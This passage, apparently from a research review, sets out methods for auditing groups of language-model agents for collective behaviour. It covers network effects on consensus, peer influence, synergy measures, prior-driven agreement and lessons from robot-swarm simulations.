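Both naming-game theories assume that agents meet random partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the word probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with fixed contacts. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most often on every network.

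In the other two cases, both with GPT-4o, the winner changed. When agents met random partners, "she" beat "he" in every run with 5,000 or more agents. When each of 100,000 agents had four fixed contacts, "he" won every run. Fixed contacts also changed whether groups agreed. Llama agents with random partners never agreed on "young" or "old" in groups of 1,000 or more, but with four fixed contacts each they always did. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the contacts before every encounter, the agreement disappeared. Agents that meet repeatedly develop related memories, and a calculation that treats contacts as independent does not account for this.

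Calculations that assume random partners can also make a convention look harder to overturn than it is, because they treat every position in the network as the same. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when those agents occupied random positions and 3% when they occupied the best-connected ones.

The length of agents' memory also affects group behaviour. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) ran the naming game on eight networks of 16 agents that remembered 2, 5 or 10 encounters. As De Nobili and colleagues summarise the results, longer memories slowed agreement in decentralised networks but made centralised ones settle faster into separate groups. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a prediction based on agents with short memories holds for agents with longer ones.

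### Mixed models and written messages

If agents see only how many contacts have acted, predicting the behaviour of a population with several models requires one response function per model. These functions are not enough when agents read one another's arguments, because the effect of a message can depend on both the model that wrote it and the model that reads it.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one agent's answer influences another's, for seven models with public weights. Two agents first labelled a text independently, for example as literal or sarcastic. When they disagreed, one of them saw the other's label and explanation and decided again. The influence score runs from 0, if seeing the other agent's answer has no effect, to 1, if the agent deciding again always switches.

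The influence scores depended on which models were paired, and neither a model's size nor its certainty when working alone reliably predicted them. Gemma 27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, yet it was the most easily swayed of the large models, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89. Including a model's own earlier answer in its prompt made a difference for some models but not others. When Llama 70B tried to influence Qwen 72B, the score was 0.13 with Qwen's earlier answer in the prompt and 0.76 without it. When Qwen tried to influence Llama, the score was 0.53 either way. These measurements cover one exchange between two agents and do not show what an agent does after hearing from several others.

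Researchers can also learn the rule from groups instead of from isolated agents. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that discussed mathematics questions or political statements in writing for eight rounds. Each agent had a persona, and its prompt separated messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts an agent's next opinion from its persona, the question and its contacts' current opinions, with different weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts.

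The formula predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, compared with 50% for assuming that nobody changes their mind. A mean-field version, in which the average opinion of the whole group influenced every agent, scored about 54% to 74%. When the formula predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions, its accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%, compared with 53% to 65% for assuming no change. The approach also predicted the next round with about 80% accuracy in a mixed group of 64 agents, half built on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

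No formula could have predicted the outcome for every group, because runs with identical agents, questions and connections often ended differently. The fitted formula was better at predicting how common each type of outcome would be. Its estimates for types such as a lasting split or a change of majority were off by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. An auditor has to run many groups before using this method, so it saves effort mainly when there are many further questions or networks to examine.

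### Agents with tools

Agents with tools respond to more than their neighbours' choices. If the agents share a server, the auditor would have to measure how many requests an agent sends at different error rates, waiting times and stages of its task. Each agent's requests change the conditions for the others, so the calculation has to track the state of the server as well as the agents.

Baumann and Starnini suggest refining such measurements step by step. The auditor starts with a single response function, then adds a separate function for each persona, and then the agent's history, until the calculated group behaviour matches the simulation. If a gap remains, the measurement still leaves out something that affects the agents.

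An agent with tools can also do something that is not on the auditor's list of possible actions. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, an auditor who measured only how often an agent submits a job or waits would have missed the background programs that caused the overload. A few full runs with the real agents can reveal such actions, which the auditor can then add to the measurements.

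## Telling collective behaviour from its look-alikes

Fifty copies of one language model, asked separately whether the Earth is flat, will probably all say no. They agree because they share their training, without having influenced one another. If they had discussed the question first and still agreed, an auditor who saw only their final answers could not tell whether the discussion had made any difference.

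The repair depends on why the agents fail together. If they fail because they share a model, the owner has to change the model or add different ones. If they fail because they influence one another, the owner can change how they are connected.

### Runs without contact and shuffled records

The simplest check is to compare the population with a null model, a version of the population or its records from which the auditor has removed any real coordination. For example, the auditor can run the same agents on the same task without contact between them.

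*Redundancy Is Not Independence* compared group and solo runs of the same agents on four contested topics. Each group had 25 agents, each with a persona and an assigned opinion. In the group runs, each agent read its own previous message and those of its neighbours for ten rounds. In the solo runs, the agents read only their own previous messages. Both versions started from identical first messages. A separate model then scored each message from "strongly against" to "strongly for", and the variance of these scores measured how much the agents differed.

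The solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average by rewriting their own messages. Someone comparing only the first and last rounds of a discussion would have attributed this loss to the discussion. Contact also had an effect, since groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. The groups also ended with more extreme opinions, so the agents were not simply converging on a middle position. Since all the runs used the same three random seeds, the 108 comparisons are not fully independent.

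A solo run must keep all the conditions of the group run except contact between the agents. If the solo agents had answered only once, the comparison would not have shown the 44%. Agents that all start a daily report at 9 a.m. will send requests at the same moment even if they never affect one another, so their solo runs need the same schedule.

An auditor who cannot rerun a population can shuffle its records, for example by comparing one agent's Monday records with another agent's Tuesday records. If these match as well as records from the same day, a shared routine explains the match. If the match disappears, the agents may have influenced each other, or they may have reacted separately to the same event. Shuffling cannot distinguish these explanations, but the auditor can do so by running an agent alone and including the event.

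### Information that only the group carries

A solo run shows whether contact changed the outcome, but not how the agents' actions combined to produce it. Synergy measures one way they can combine. It is information about an outcome that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and the system fails if their choices differ:

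| Agent A | Agent B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Works |
| 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 1 | 0 | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | Works |

The system fails half of the time. Learning only A's choice doesn't change the chance of failure, so it gives 0 bits of information about the outcome. The same is true of B's choice. An observer who knows both choices knows the outcome, which is 1 bit, the information in one fair coin toss. All of this information is synergy, because neither choice gives any of it alone. This is a parity rule, because the outcome depends on whether the sum of the choices is odd or even.

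Now suppose that both agents copy the same coin toss and the system fails whenever it comes up 1. Each agent alone gives 1 bit, and both together still give only 1 bit. This shared information is called redundancy. Partial information decomposition splits what two agents reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

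### Tests on a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low, so they affect one another only through this feedback.

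Identical agents usually get stuck. If the target is 87, ten guesses of 8 add up to 80 and ten guesses of 9 add up to 90, so the group swings between too low and too high. The group can succeed only if the agents differ, for example if seven guess 9 and three guess 8.

Riedl's pairwise measure calculates how much information two agents' current guesses give together about their next guesses that neither gives alone. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. This measure cannot detect synergy that requires three or more agents.

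The practical criterion can, but it needs a group-level variable V. Here V is the group's error, the total minus the target. If Xₖ is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target, the score is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

A positive score means that the group's current error reveals more about its next error than the agents' separate contributions add up to.

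Short games can produce high scores by chance, so Riedl compares each score with scores from shuffled records. The row shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the round's total but destroys any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low. The column shuffle reorders short blocks of rounds, which keeps each agent's guesses within a block but breaks up the longer sequence of reactions. Comparing the two shuffles helps show whether a score depends on who guesses what or on how the agents adapt over time.

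Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules and advice to guess the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a short biography for each agent. The third prompt added both a biography and an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
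| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above the shuffled baseline, all groups together | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less clearly |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |
| Guesses of three agents jointly predict the next error | No | No | Yes |

The three prompts led to similar success rates. Riedl concludes that agents told to think about the others took on complementary roles while working towards the same goal. Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither predicted success by itself.

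These tests are better at comparing large sets of groups than at diagnosing a single group. The practical criterion was significant in only about 3.5% of individual groups, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance at Riedl's cutoff. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups.

The pairwise results also depended on the baseline. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two. Only the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy after correcting for steady trends over time, while only the third set did after correcting for what simple agents that always guess the middle would do. Two auditors who each used just one of these baselines could have reached opposite conclusions about which prompt produces coordination.

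In repeats with other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved 51% to 75% of games, depending on the prompt, while the small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14%. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in endless loops. For example, when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, an agent could find no whole number in between and didn't realise that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

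### Why synergy is hard to measure

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers often call a group more than the sum of its parts without giving a testable definition. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome. Their definition is narrower than one based on verdicts, which requires only that every agent passes alone and the group fails.

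Synergy is hard to measure even when it is precisely defined. Ten agents whose guesses are only "high" or "low" can produce 1,024 combinations, and a game of 20 rounds shows at most 20 of them. With so little data, chance patterns look like information, and the estimates come out too high. Subtracting the estimate computed from shuffled records corrects some of this error.

The number of agents is another obstacle. A full decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four, according to *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026). Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more. Auditors of larger groups have to examine small subsets or use a summary such as the practical criterion.

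Researchers also disagree about how to calculate redundancy, and therefore synergy. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two agents both act, and each acts half the time. Their actions together determine the outcome, so they carry 0.81 bits of information about it. A common definition treats the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another counts as synergy only what someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either agent's action, which gives 0.31 bits. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting results under more than one definition and first testing the software on simple systems with known answers, such as the parity rule.

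Most agents write text rather than numbers. Goodall and colleagues measure how much better a language model predicts a passage when it is given an earlier one. In student essays, two premises that supported the same claim shared 0.63 bits of information about it per token (roughly a word), compared with 0.12 for randomly matched premises. An auditor could try the same measurement on agents' messages.

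### Why a harmful group can score low

Redundancy lowers the score on the practical criterion, and identical agents are highly redundant. Suppose ten of them share a server and all retry their requests at the same time. The server is overloaded half of the time, in long stretches, so its current state predicts its next state almost perfectly. Any one agent's current behaviour predicts it equally well. The server's state and each agent therefore provide about 1 bit of information each about the server's next state. The score subtracts the agents' total from the server's, which gives about 1 − 10 = −9. With 56 such agents it would be about −55. The score is negative in both cases even though the failure comes from the group, since each agent would recover alone.

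*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the criterion, warned that the formula can miss real emergence because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it. A positive score is evidence of synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive.

Information shared among the parts can lower the score substantially. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated the score for ten simulated birds, using the centre of the flock as the group-level variable. A loose flock scored 0.63, but a tight one, in which the birds moved almost alike, scored −1.39. They then added back the information shared by all the birds, multiplied by the number of birds minus one, which raised the tight flock's score to 0.66. For schools of ten real fish, the same correction raised the average score from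 −0.01 to 0.98.

However, the correction would not identify the server problem. It would add 9 × 1 bit to −9, for a score of 0, even though the server is still overloaded. The score correctly reflects that the ten agents together reveal nothing about the overload that one of them does not reveal alone.

Synergy is therefore not necessary for harm, nor is it sufficient, since the complementary roles in the guessing game were useful. An auditor should check the group's outcome against the specification to decide whether the group failed, then rerun the agents without contact to decide whether interaction caused the failure. A synergy score can then help describe how the agents' actions combine.

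### Averaging or a shared prior

When a discussion ends in agreement, the agents may have averaged their opinions or moved to an answer the model already favoured, called its prior. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two by starting groups from different average opinions.

Each agent gives its opinion as a number from 0 to 100. Let m₀ be the group's average at the start, m the average at the end and p the model's prior. Then

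m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp,

where κ measures how far the prior replaces the group's starting opinion. The auditor plots the final averages against the starting averages and reads off two numbers. The slope of the line is 1 − κ. The bias is the average change from start to finish, κ(p − m₀). If the agents simply average their opinions, the slope is 1 and the bias is 0. If the prior takes over completely, the slope is 0, because every group ends in the same place wherever it started.

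For the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents started at about 48 on average, and the model's prior was about 2. The measured slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. This predicts a bias of about −46, and the measured bias was −46.2.

Yang ran the test on six claims with four models, five times each. The table shows the bias:

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
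|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the first four claims, groups of all four models averaged their starting positions. On vaccines and the flat Earth, the prior moved the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups far from those positions. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, although its bias of −6.5 is clearly different from zero.

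When the prior is near 0, the limit itself might distort the averages, because opinions cannot go below 0. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers lie inside the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface that water covers (71%). Groups of Qwen3.7-Max agents moved to the model's own answer on all three facts, rising if they started below it and falling if they started above it. GPT-5.5 and Claude groups did so on two of the three. Gemini groups mostly stayed near their starting average, as did DeepSeek groups on two facts. Each model had only three runs per fact, so the less clear-cut results are uncertain.

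*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that agents tended to reach a consensus in line with science, and attributed this to a strong inherent bias towards accurate information. Yang argues from the results above that this explanation treats two processes as one. Agents average their opinions on debatable claims but are pulled towards the model's prior on settled facts, and in Yang's account the balance between the two depends on the model. Because Yang used models from 2026, the reanalysis shows that the original explanation does not hold for all models, but it cannot establish what happened in the original groups.

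Agreement that comes from the prior, which Yang calls an "artifact", is not necessarily a worse outcome. Gemini groups faithfully averaged the beliefs they had been given about a flat Earth, so any initial belief in it persisted. An auditor concerned about false beliefs would prefer the groups that followed their prior.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) uses another sign that a group is not just averaging: agents' confidence moves outside the group's starting range. If three agents start 30%, 40% and 50% confident in a diagnosis, averaging can never take any of them above 50%. In the experiments, groups of three Llama 3.1 70B agents often went beyond the starting range. A formula that gave each agent a hidden belief explained 44% of the variation in new runs, compared with about 5% for formulas without one. For gpt-oss-20b, adding hidden beliefs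 made the predictions worse. A solo run would still be useful, because agents may also leave the starting range when a discussion produces a good argument.

### Influence in pairs and in groups

Yang also measured how strongly one agent influences another. An agent sees a neighbour's opinion, which the experimenter varies, and then gives its own opinion again. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's opinion against the neighbour's. If the neighbour's opinion rises by 60 points and the agent's rises by 9, the coupling gain is 9/60 = 0.15. A value of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and 1 means it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

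The measurements of coupling gain were precise and hardly changed when Yang reworded the prompt. But for the two models tested, a number that did not come from any agent had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion. The coupling gain therefore measures how an agent responds to evidence in general, rather than to social pressure.

Yang then measured group pull, how far an agent moves towards a group of others who argue for a different position in writing. Finally, groups of six agents discussed a question in writing. The last column shows how far apart their opinions were at the end:

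| Model | Coupling gain in pairs | Group pull | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

Claude agents agreed most readily and DeepSeek agents least, but an auditor relying on the coupling gain would have expected the reverse. Group pull correctly distinguished the models that converged from those that stayed divided, including in groups of ten and in sparser networks.

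Across sixteen models, eleven of them newly added, groups with a stronger pull tended to end closer together (r = −0.70 between group pull and final spread, p = 0.008). Group pull accounted for about half of the variation in final spread between models. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception, with a strong group pull but lasting disagreement.

The evidence that models with more influence in pairs generally have less in groups is only suggestive. Across fifteen models the correlation was −0.48 (p = 0.07), and the groups were small, with six to ten agents, and ran for few rounds. If the result holds up, it would rule out the usual formulas in which an agent adds up or averages its neighbours' influences, since under those an agent that responds to one neighbour must also respond to several who agree. It is safer for an auditor to measure influence under the conditions of the real network, with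 the same number of neighbours and the same kind of messages.

None of the five models in the table moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion, so Yang found no sign that groups of these models polarise by themselves. When two communities started with opposing views, the gap between them shrank to 38–55% of its original size. It stayed about the same only when the agents were prompted to show confirmation bias, favouring information that fits existing beliefs.

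### When the test produces the behaviour

An instruction to show confirmation bias makes an agent's stubbornness a result of the prompt. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes how common such problems are in simulations of human society. It reviews 576 studies from 350 papers against six principles:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another |
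| Interaction | Agents respond to other agents, not to figures the researcher made up |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not just with a theory |

According to the review, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle. Six recent models, given the studies' prompts, correctly guessed the purpose of the experiment 65.2% of the time.

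The researchers also repeated five experiments after changing them to meet the principles. In a simulation of fake news, removing an instruction to show confirmation bias cut the share of agents that believed the story from 56% to 33%. In another experiment, agents decided who their friends and enemies were. When they had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading a list, the share of groups of three that fitted a well-known theory of social balance fell from 61% to 34%. That change also gave them less information, so hiding the theory explains only part of the fall. A simulation of how friendship networks grow gave much the same pattern as before.

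The figures on prompts are uncertain. Language models judged whether a prompt pushed agents towards a result, and the share of studies they approved ranged from 28% to 73%, depending on the model. The models agreed only moderately with human judges. Being able to name an experiment when asked also doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, although some agents in the friendship experiment cited the theory in their reasoning.

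The principles apply to claims about people, and the paper exempts studies of machine groups in their own right. An auditor does not need to compare agents with human data, or to give them varied personalities if the real population consists of identical copies. Minimal control and unawareness still matter, but if the owner's prompt tells agents to follow the majority, that instruction is part of the population and the auditor should leave it in. The auditor should remove only what the test has added, including any wording that tells the agents they are being tested.

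## What carries over from simulation and robots, and what does not

Applying swarm results to software agents means generalising from simulated robots to physical ones, then from physical robots to software agents. Behaviour may differ at each step. If the auditor tests a copy of a population instead of the one in use, the copy may also behave differently.

### Why small errors grow in a group

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves when deployed. Engineers design most swarm software in simulation because thousands of trials with real robots would take too long. Every simulator gets some details wrong, such as friction between robots.

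In a group, such errors can build up because each robot changes the conditions for the others. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect with 20 e-puck robots. Simulated robots slipped past one another and along the walls, while real ones got stuck. The more robots gathered in one area, the further their behaviour departed from the simulation.

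Near a tipping point, a very small error in simulating each agent can reverse the result for the group. Suppose an auditor simulates the retry example with 55 agents that each send 9 requests a minute, but the real agents send 9.2, about 2% more. In the simulation, the failures stop in the sixth minute after the outage. In the real system, 506 requests fail during the outage, 12 more than that system's tipping value of 494. The excess doubles every minute, and after ten minutes more than 12,000 requests a minute are failing.

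### When the winner in simulation loses

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) compared two automatic ways of designing a swarm's control software. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. Vanilla combines 12 ready-made modules, such as "stop" or "move towards the light", and adjusts their settings. The robots had to gather in one place or collect items. EvoStick's designs did better in simulation, but Vanilla's did better on 20 real e-puck robots.

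The two methods also used different search algorithms, which might have explained the result. Francesca and colleagues therefore used Vanilla's algorithm to design neural networks, and it never did better than EvoStick. Overfitting is the more likely explanation. A neural network can produce far more behaviours than 12 modules can, so a search has more chances to find one that works only because of the simulator's errors.

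Human designers can overfit too. In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) had five experts design control software for five new tasks. The experts were surprised that their software did better on real robots when they could use only Vanilla's modules than when they could write whatever they liked.

Hasselmann and colleagues then tested nine neural-network methods on five tasks. In simulation, all of them clearly beat random movement. On real robots, they were only marginally better than random movement, and the differences between the methods disappeared. Random movement worked about equally well in both settings, which Hasselmann and colleagues take as a sign that the simulator was reasonably accurate. But randomly moving robots are less likely to crowd together, and the simulator was least accurate in crowds.

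A more recent reversal between simulation and physical robots is less certain. In *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours*, Ellis, Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for tiny robots to find food: following a leader along a line of beacons, or searching alone at random. In the largest arena, the guided physical robot took a median of 120 seconds and the lone one 157. In simulation, the lone robot was faster, with a median of 259 seconds against 317 for the guided one.

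None of these direct comparisons was statistically significant, since the physical experiment had only 5 guided runs and 15 lone runs in each arena. Ellis and colleagues found significant differences after combining the runs into 3,003 artificial journeys, but these journeys reuse the same few runs, so they are not independent. The simulated robots also had different turning times and distance settings, so physics may not explain the whole difference.

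An auditor's search for failures can overfit to the simulator, just as a search for good designs can. It may find conditions that cause a failure only in simulation, and a comparison of two populations in simulation may favour the less safe one.

### Imitating the gap with a second simulator

Physical tests are slow, so Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, looked for a way to reveal overfitting without them. They designed control software in one simulator and tested it in another, which they call a pseudo-reality. By trial and error, they changed the second simulator until it reproduced the reversal between EvoStick and Vanilla. Changes to three noise settings were enough:

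| Setting | Original simulator | Altered simulator | Range for random simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel noise | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Light sensor noise | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Proximity sensor noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Ground sensor noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Probability of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The designs did worse in the altered simulator even though it is no more complex than the original. So a drop in performance doesn't require the extra complexity of the real world, which engineers often blame when designs fail on real robots. Ligot and Birattari also drew settings at random from the ranges in the last column to avoid relying on one hand-picked simulator.

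These first experiments showed only that the method could imitate a result it had been tuned to imitate. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, therefore applied it to 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies, covering 45 tasks. The real performance of every program was already known. They measured the error of each prediction as

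error = ((predicted performance − real performance) / real performance)².

An error of 1 means that the prediction was off by 100% of the real value, and an error of 0.26 means that it was off by about 51%. They also checked how often each method picked the better of two programs:

| Simulator used for the prediction | Median error | Prediction off by | Better program picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 100% | 47% |
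| Altered | 0.26 | 51% | 54% |
| One random simulator | 0.41 | 64% | 51% |
| Median of 50 random simulators | 0.295 | 54% | 53% |

The altered simulator predicted performance much better than the original, but it was barely better than chance at predicting which of two programs would perform better. It did best when the programs came from different kinds of design method, such as a neural network and a set of modules. Its predictions were then right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the original simulator. For two programs of the same kind, every prediction method tested was right less than half of the time.

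The altered simulator is useful because it differs from the original. If a program's performance changes sharply when the noise changes, the program probably depends on details of the simulator that the real world does not share. The altered simulator is no more accurate, though. When Ligot and Birattari used it to design new software, EvoStick's programs lost 86% of their performance on real robots, compared with 81% for those designed in the original simulator.

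### Using simulation to choose physical experiments

Some researchers accept that the gap between simulation and reality will remain and use simulation only to decide what to try on real robots. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted robots to form a rotating circle by following one rule: turn left if you detect anything, otherwise turn right. They measured single robots, built a simple simulator from the measurements and ran 56 simulations to map which speeds and turning rates produced a circle, an oval, colliding clusters or separate groups.

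Only 5 of 9 physical experiments matched the map. But the researchers used it to decide where to start, and six real robots formed a circle within the first few attempts. An auditor could likewise use a rough simulation to choose a few expensive runs with the real agents.

*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes simulating robots that are less capable than the real ones, in harsher surroundings. If the simulated swarm still succeeds, the real one probably will too. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses this approach to search for new behaviours, with eight physical robots.

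Some group failures require capable agents, so weaker stand-ins are not always the cautious choice for a collective audit. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, groups of 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never reached agreement, while groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents always did. An auditor who used the older model to save money would have missed any harm that depends on agents agreeing.

### Comparing robots with software agents

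Even the step from the laboratory to the field is largely untested for robots. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, knew of no commercial swarm in use when they wrote. The swarm results come from simulations and small laboratory groups, and software agents differ from those robots in several ways:

| Property | Robots in a swarm | Language-model agents | Effect on swarm results |
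|---|---|---|---|
| Range of influence | Usually short, often under a metre | Any agent that shares a server, file or channel | Undermines estimates of self-repair time based on distance |
| Number of neighbours | As many as fit nearby | From one to the whole population | Undermines size thresholds calculated for robots on a grid |
| Speed | Limited by how fast robots move | From milliseconds to days, with agents acting at different times | Undermines guarantees that require simultaneous action |
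| Rules | Usually fixed during a run | Change with the context and with model updates | Undermines proofs for every group size |
| Mixture | Mostly identical, with small hardware differences | Copies of one model, or many models and owners | Supports listing the faults of one agent if all are copies, but not if they are mixed |
| Shared training | Models usually treat hardware faults as independent | Copies tend to make the same mistakes | Undermines reliability formulas that assume independence |
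| Messages | Mostly positions, identities or single bits | Text with requests, arguments and errors | Supports testing agents that communicate but cannot work; undermines short lists of faults |
| Memory | Often just the last few seconds | Conversations and files that may last for months | Undermines the assumption that a group recovers once the fault has gone |
| Copying and replay | No physical run repeats exactly | Possible if the model and tools can be reset | Supports counterfactual runs |

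Shared training may be the most important difference between robot swarms and groups of language-model agents. Winfield, Swana and colleagues write that a swarm has no common point of failure because its control is decentralised. Fifty copies of a language model can also work without a central controller, but a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead many of the others. Identical robots also share software errors, but one robot's motor failure does not usually cause another's.

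### Partial failure

The beacon swarm stalled because healthy robots responded to a neighbour's signals and could not tell that its motors had failed. Software agents can stall in the same way if one reports progress on a task it can no longer finish and the others keep waiting for the result.

The best evidence that this carries over comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiments with faulty messages. Agents often continued as if nothing were wrong when part of a message was missing, but not when the final message was lost or late. As with the robots, a faulty signal was harder to handle than no signal.

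But software agents have ways to recover that the e-pucks lacked. They can ask another agent for proof or fetch the information again, and most teams in the same experiments succeeded when they later received another table of data. More adaptable robots can recover too. Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation*, simulated six robots that collected food. In some tests, one robot was stuck on a food source or wandered around the nest entrance. The swarm could switch to other control programs from a large collection. Across all the faults tested, switching improved performance by up to 80% within 30 attempts.

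The finding that dead robots do little harm is less likely to carry over to software agents. Robots in an open arena steer around a dead neighbour, but a dead software agent may leave a file locked. It may also keep the others waiting for its result, as a crashed drone did in one of Jung and colleagues' swarms. An auditor of software agents should therefore test both complete and partial failures.

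### Reliability and group size

Bjerknes and Winfield's result that larger swarms are less reliable depends on how long recovery takes. Let N be the number of agents, λ the rate at which each one fails, T the recovery time and f the share of agents that the population can lose. About NλT agents fail during a recovery, and the population can tolerate fN failures. Expected failures stay below that limit if

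NλT < fN, or λT < f.

N cancels out, so size makes this condition harder to meet only if the recovery time grows with N. The recovery time did grow for the robots, because a larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly. If recovery always took the 879 seconds measured for ten robots, the same model would give a reliability of 97% for 10 robots and over 99.9% for 100.

Software agents have no distance to travel, but other things can slow their recovery. In the retry example, larger groups recover more slowly because the agents share a server and slow one another down. If each agent had its own server, group size would not affect recovery time.

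*Data for Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms* describes three common patterns as a swarm grows: performance keeps rising, levels off, or rises and then falls. Harwell and Gini (2020), in *Improved Swarm Engineering*, propose comparing N interacting robots with N independent ones, which separates the effect of interaction from the effect of group size. An auditor of software agents can make the same comparison and also measure recovery time at several group sizes.

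The formula leaves out shared errors, which limit how reliable the population can be. If there is a 1% chance that a faulty update disables every agent at once, adding copies cannot make the population more than 99% reliable.

### Counterfactual runs

In one respect, a method developed for swarms may work better on software agents than on physical robots. An auditor can rerun the real software agent without one of the messages it received, but nobody can put a group of robots back exactly where they were and rerun the last minute without one of them. Jung and colleagues could measure each object's influence on a drone only by calculating where a simulated drone would have gone without that object.

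An auditor who removes a message from a run has to repeat the test many times because the agents' answers are random. Later messages may refer to the removed one. An agent that reads a reply to a missing message is in a situation that could not have arisen naturally, so the auditor has to rerun everything after the removal. The outside world may also have changed since the original run. The auditor cannot unsend an email, and a hosted model may no longer be the same version.

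Removing one agent at a time can also miss causes that duplicate each other. If two agents give the same false warning and either warning alone would be enough to cause the group's behaviour, removing one agent changes nothing, so neither appears to have any influence. This is likely when the agents are copies of one model, so the auditor should also remove them in groups.

### Two views of the analogy

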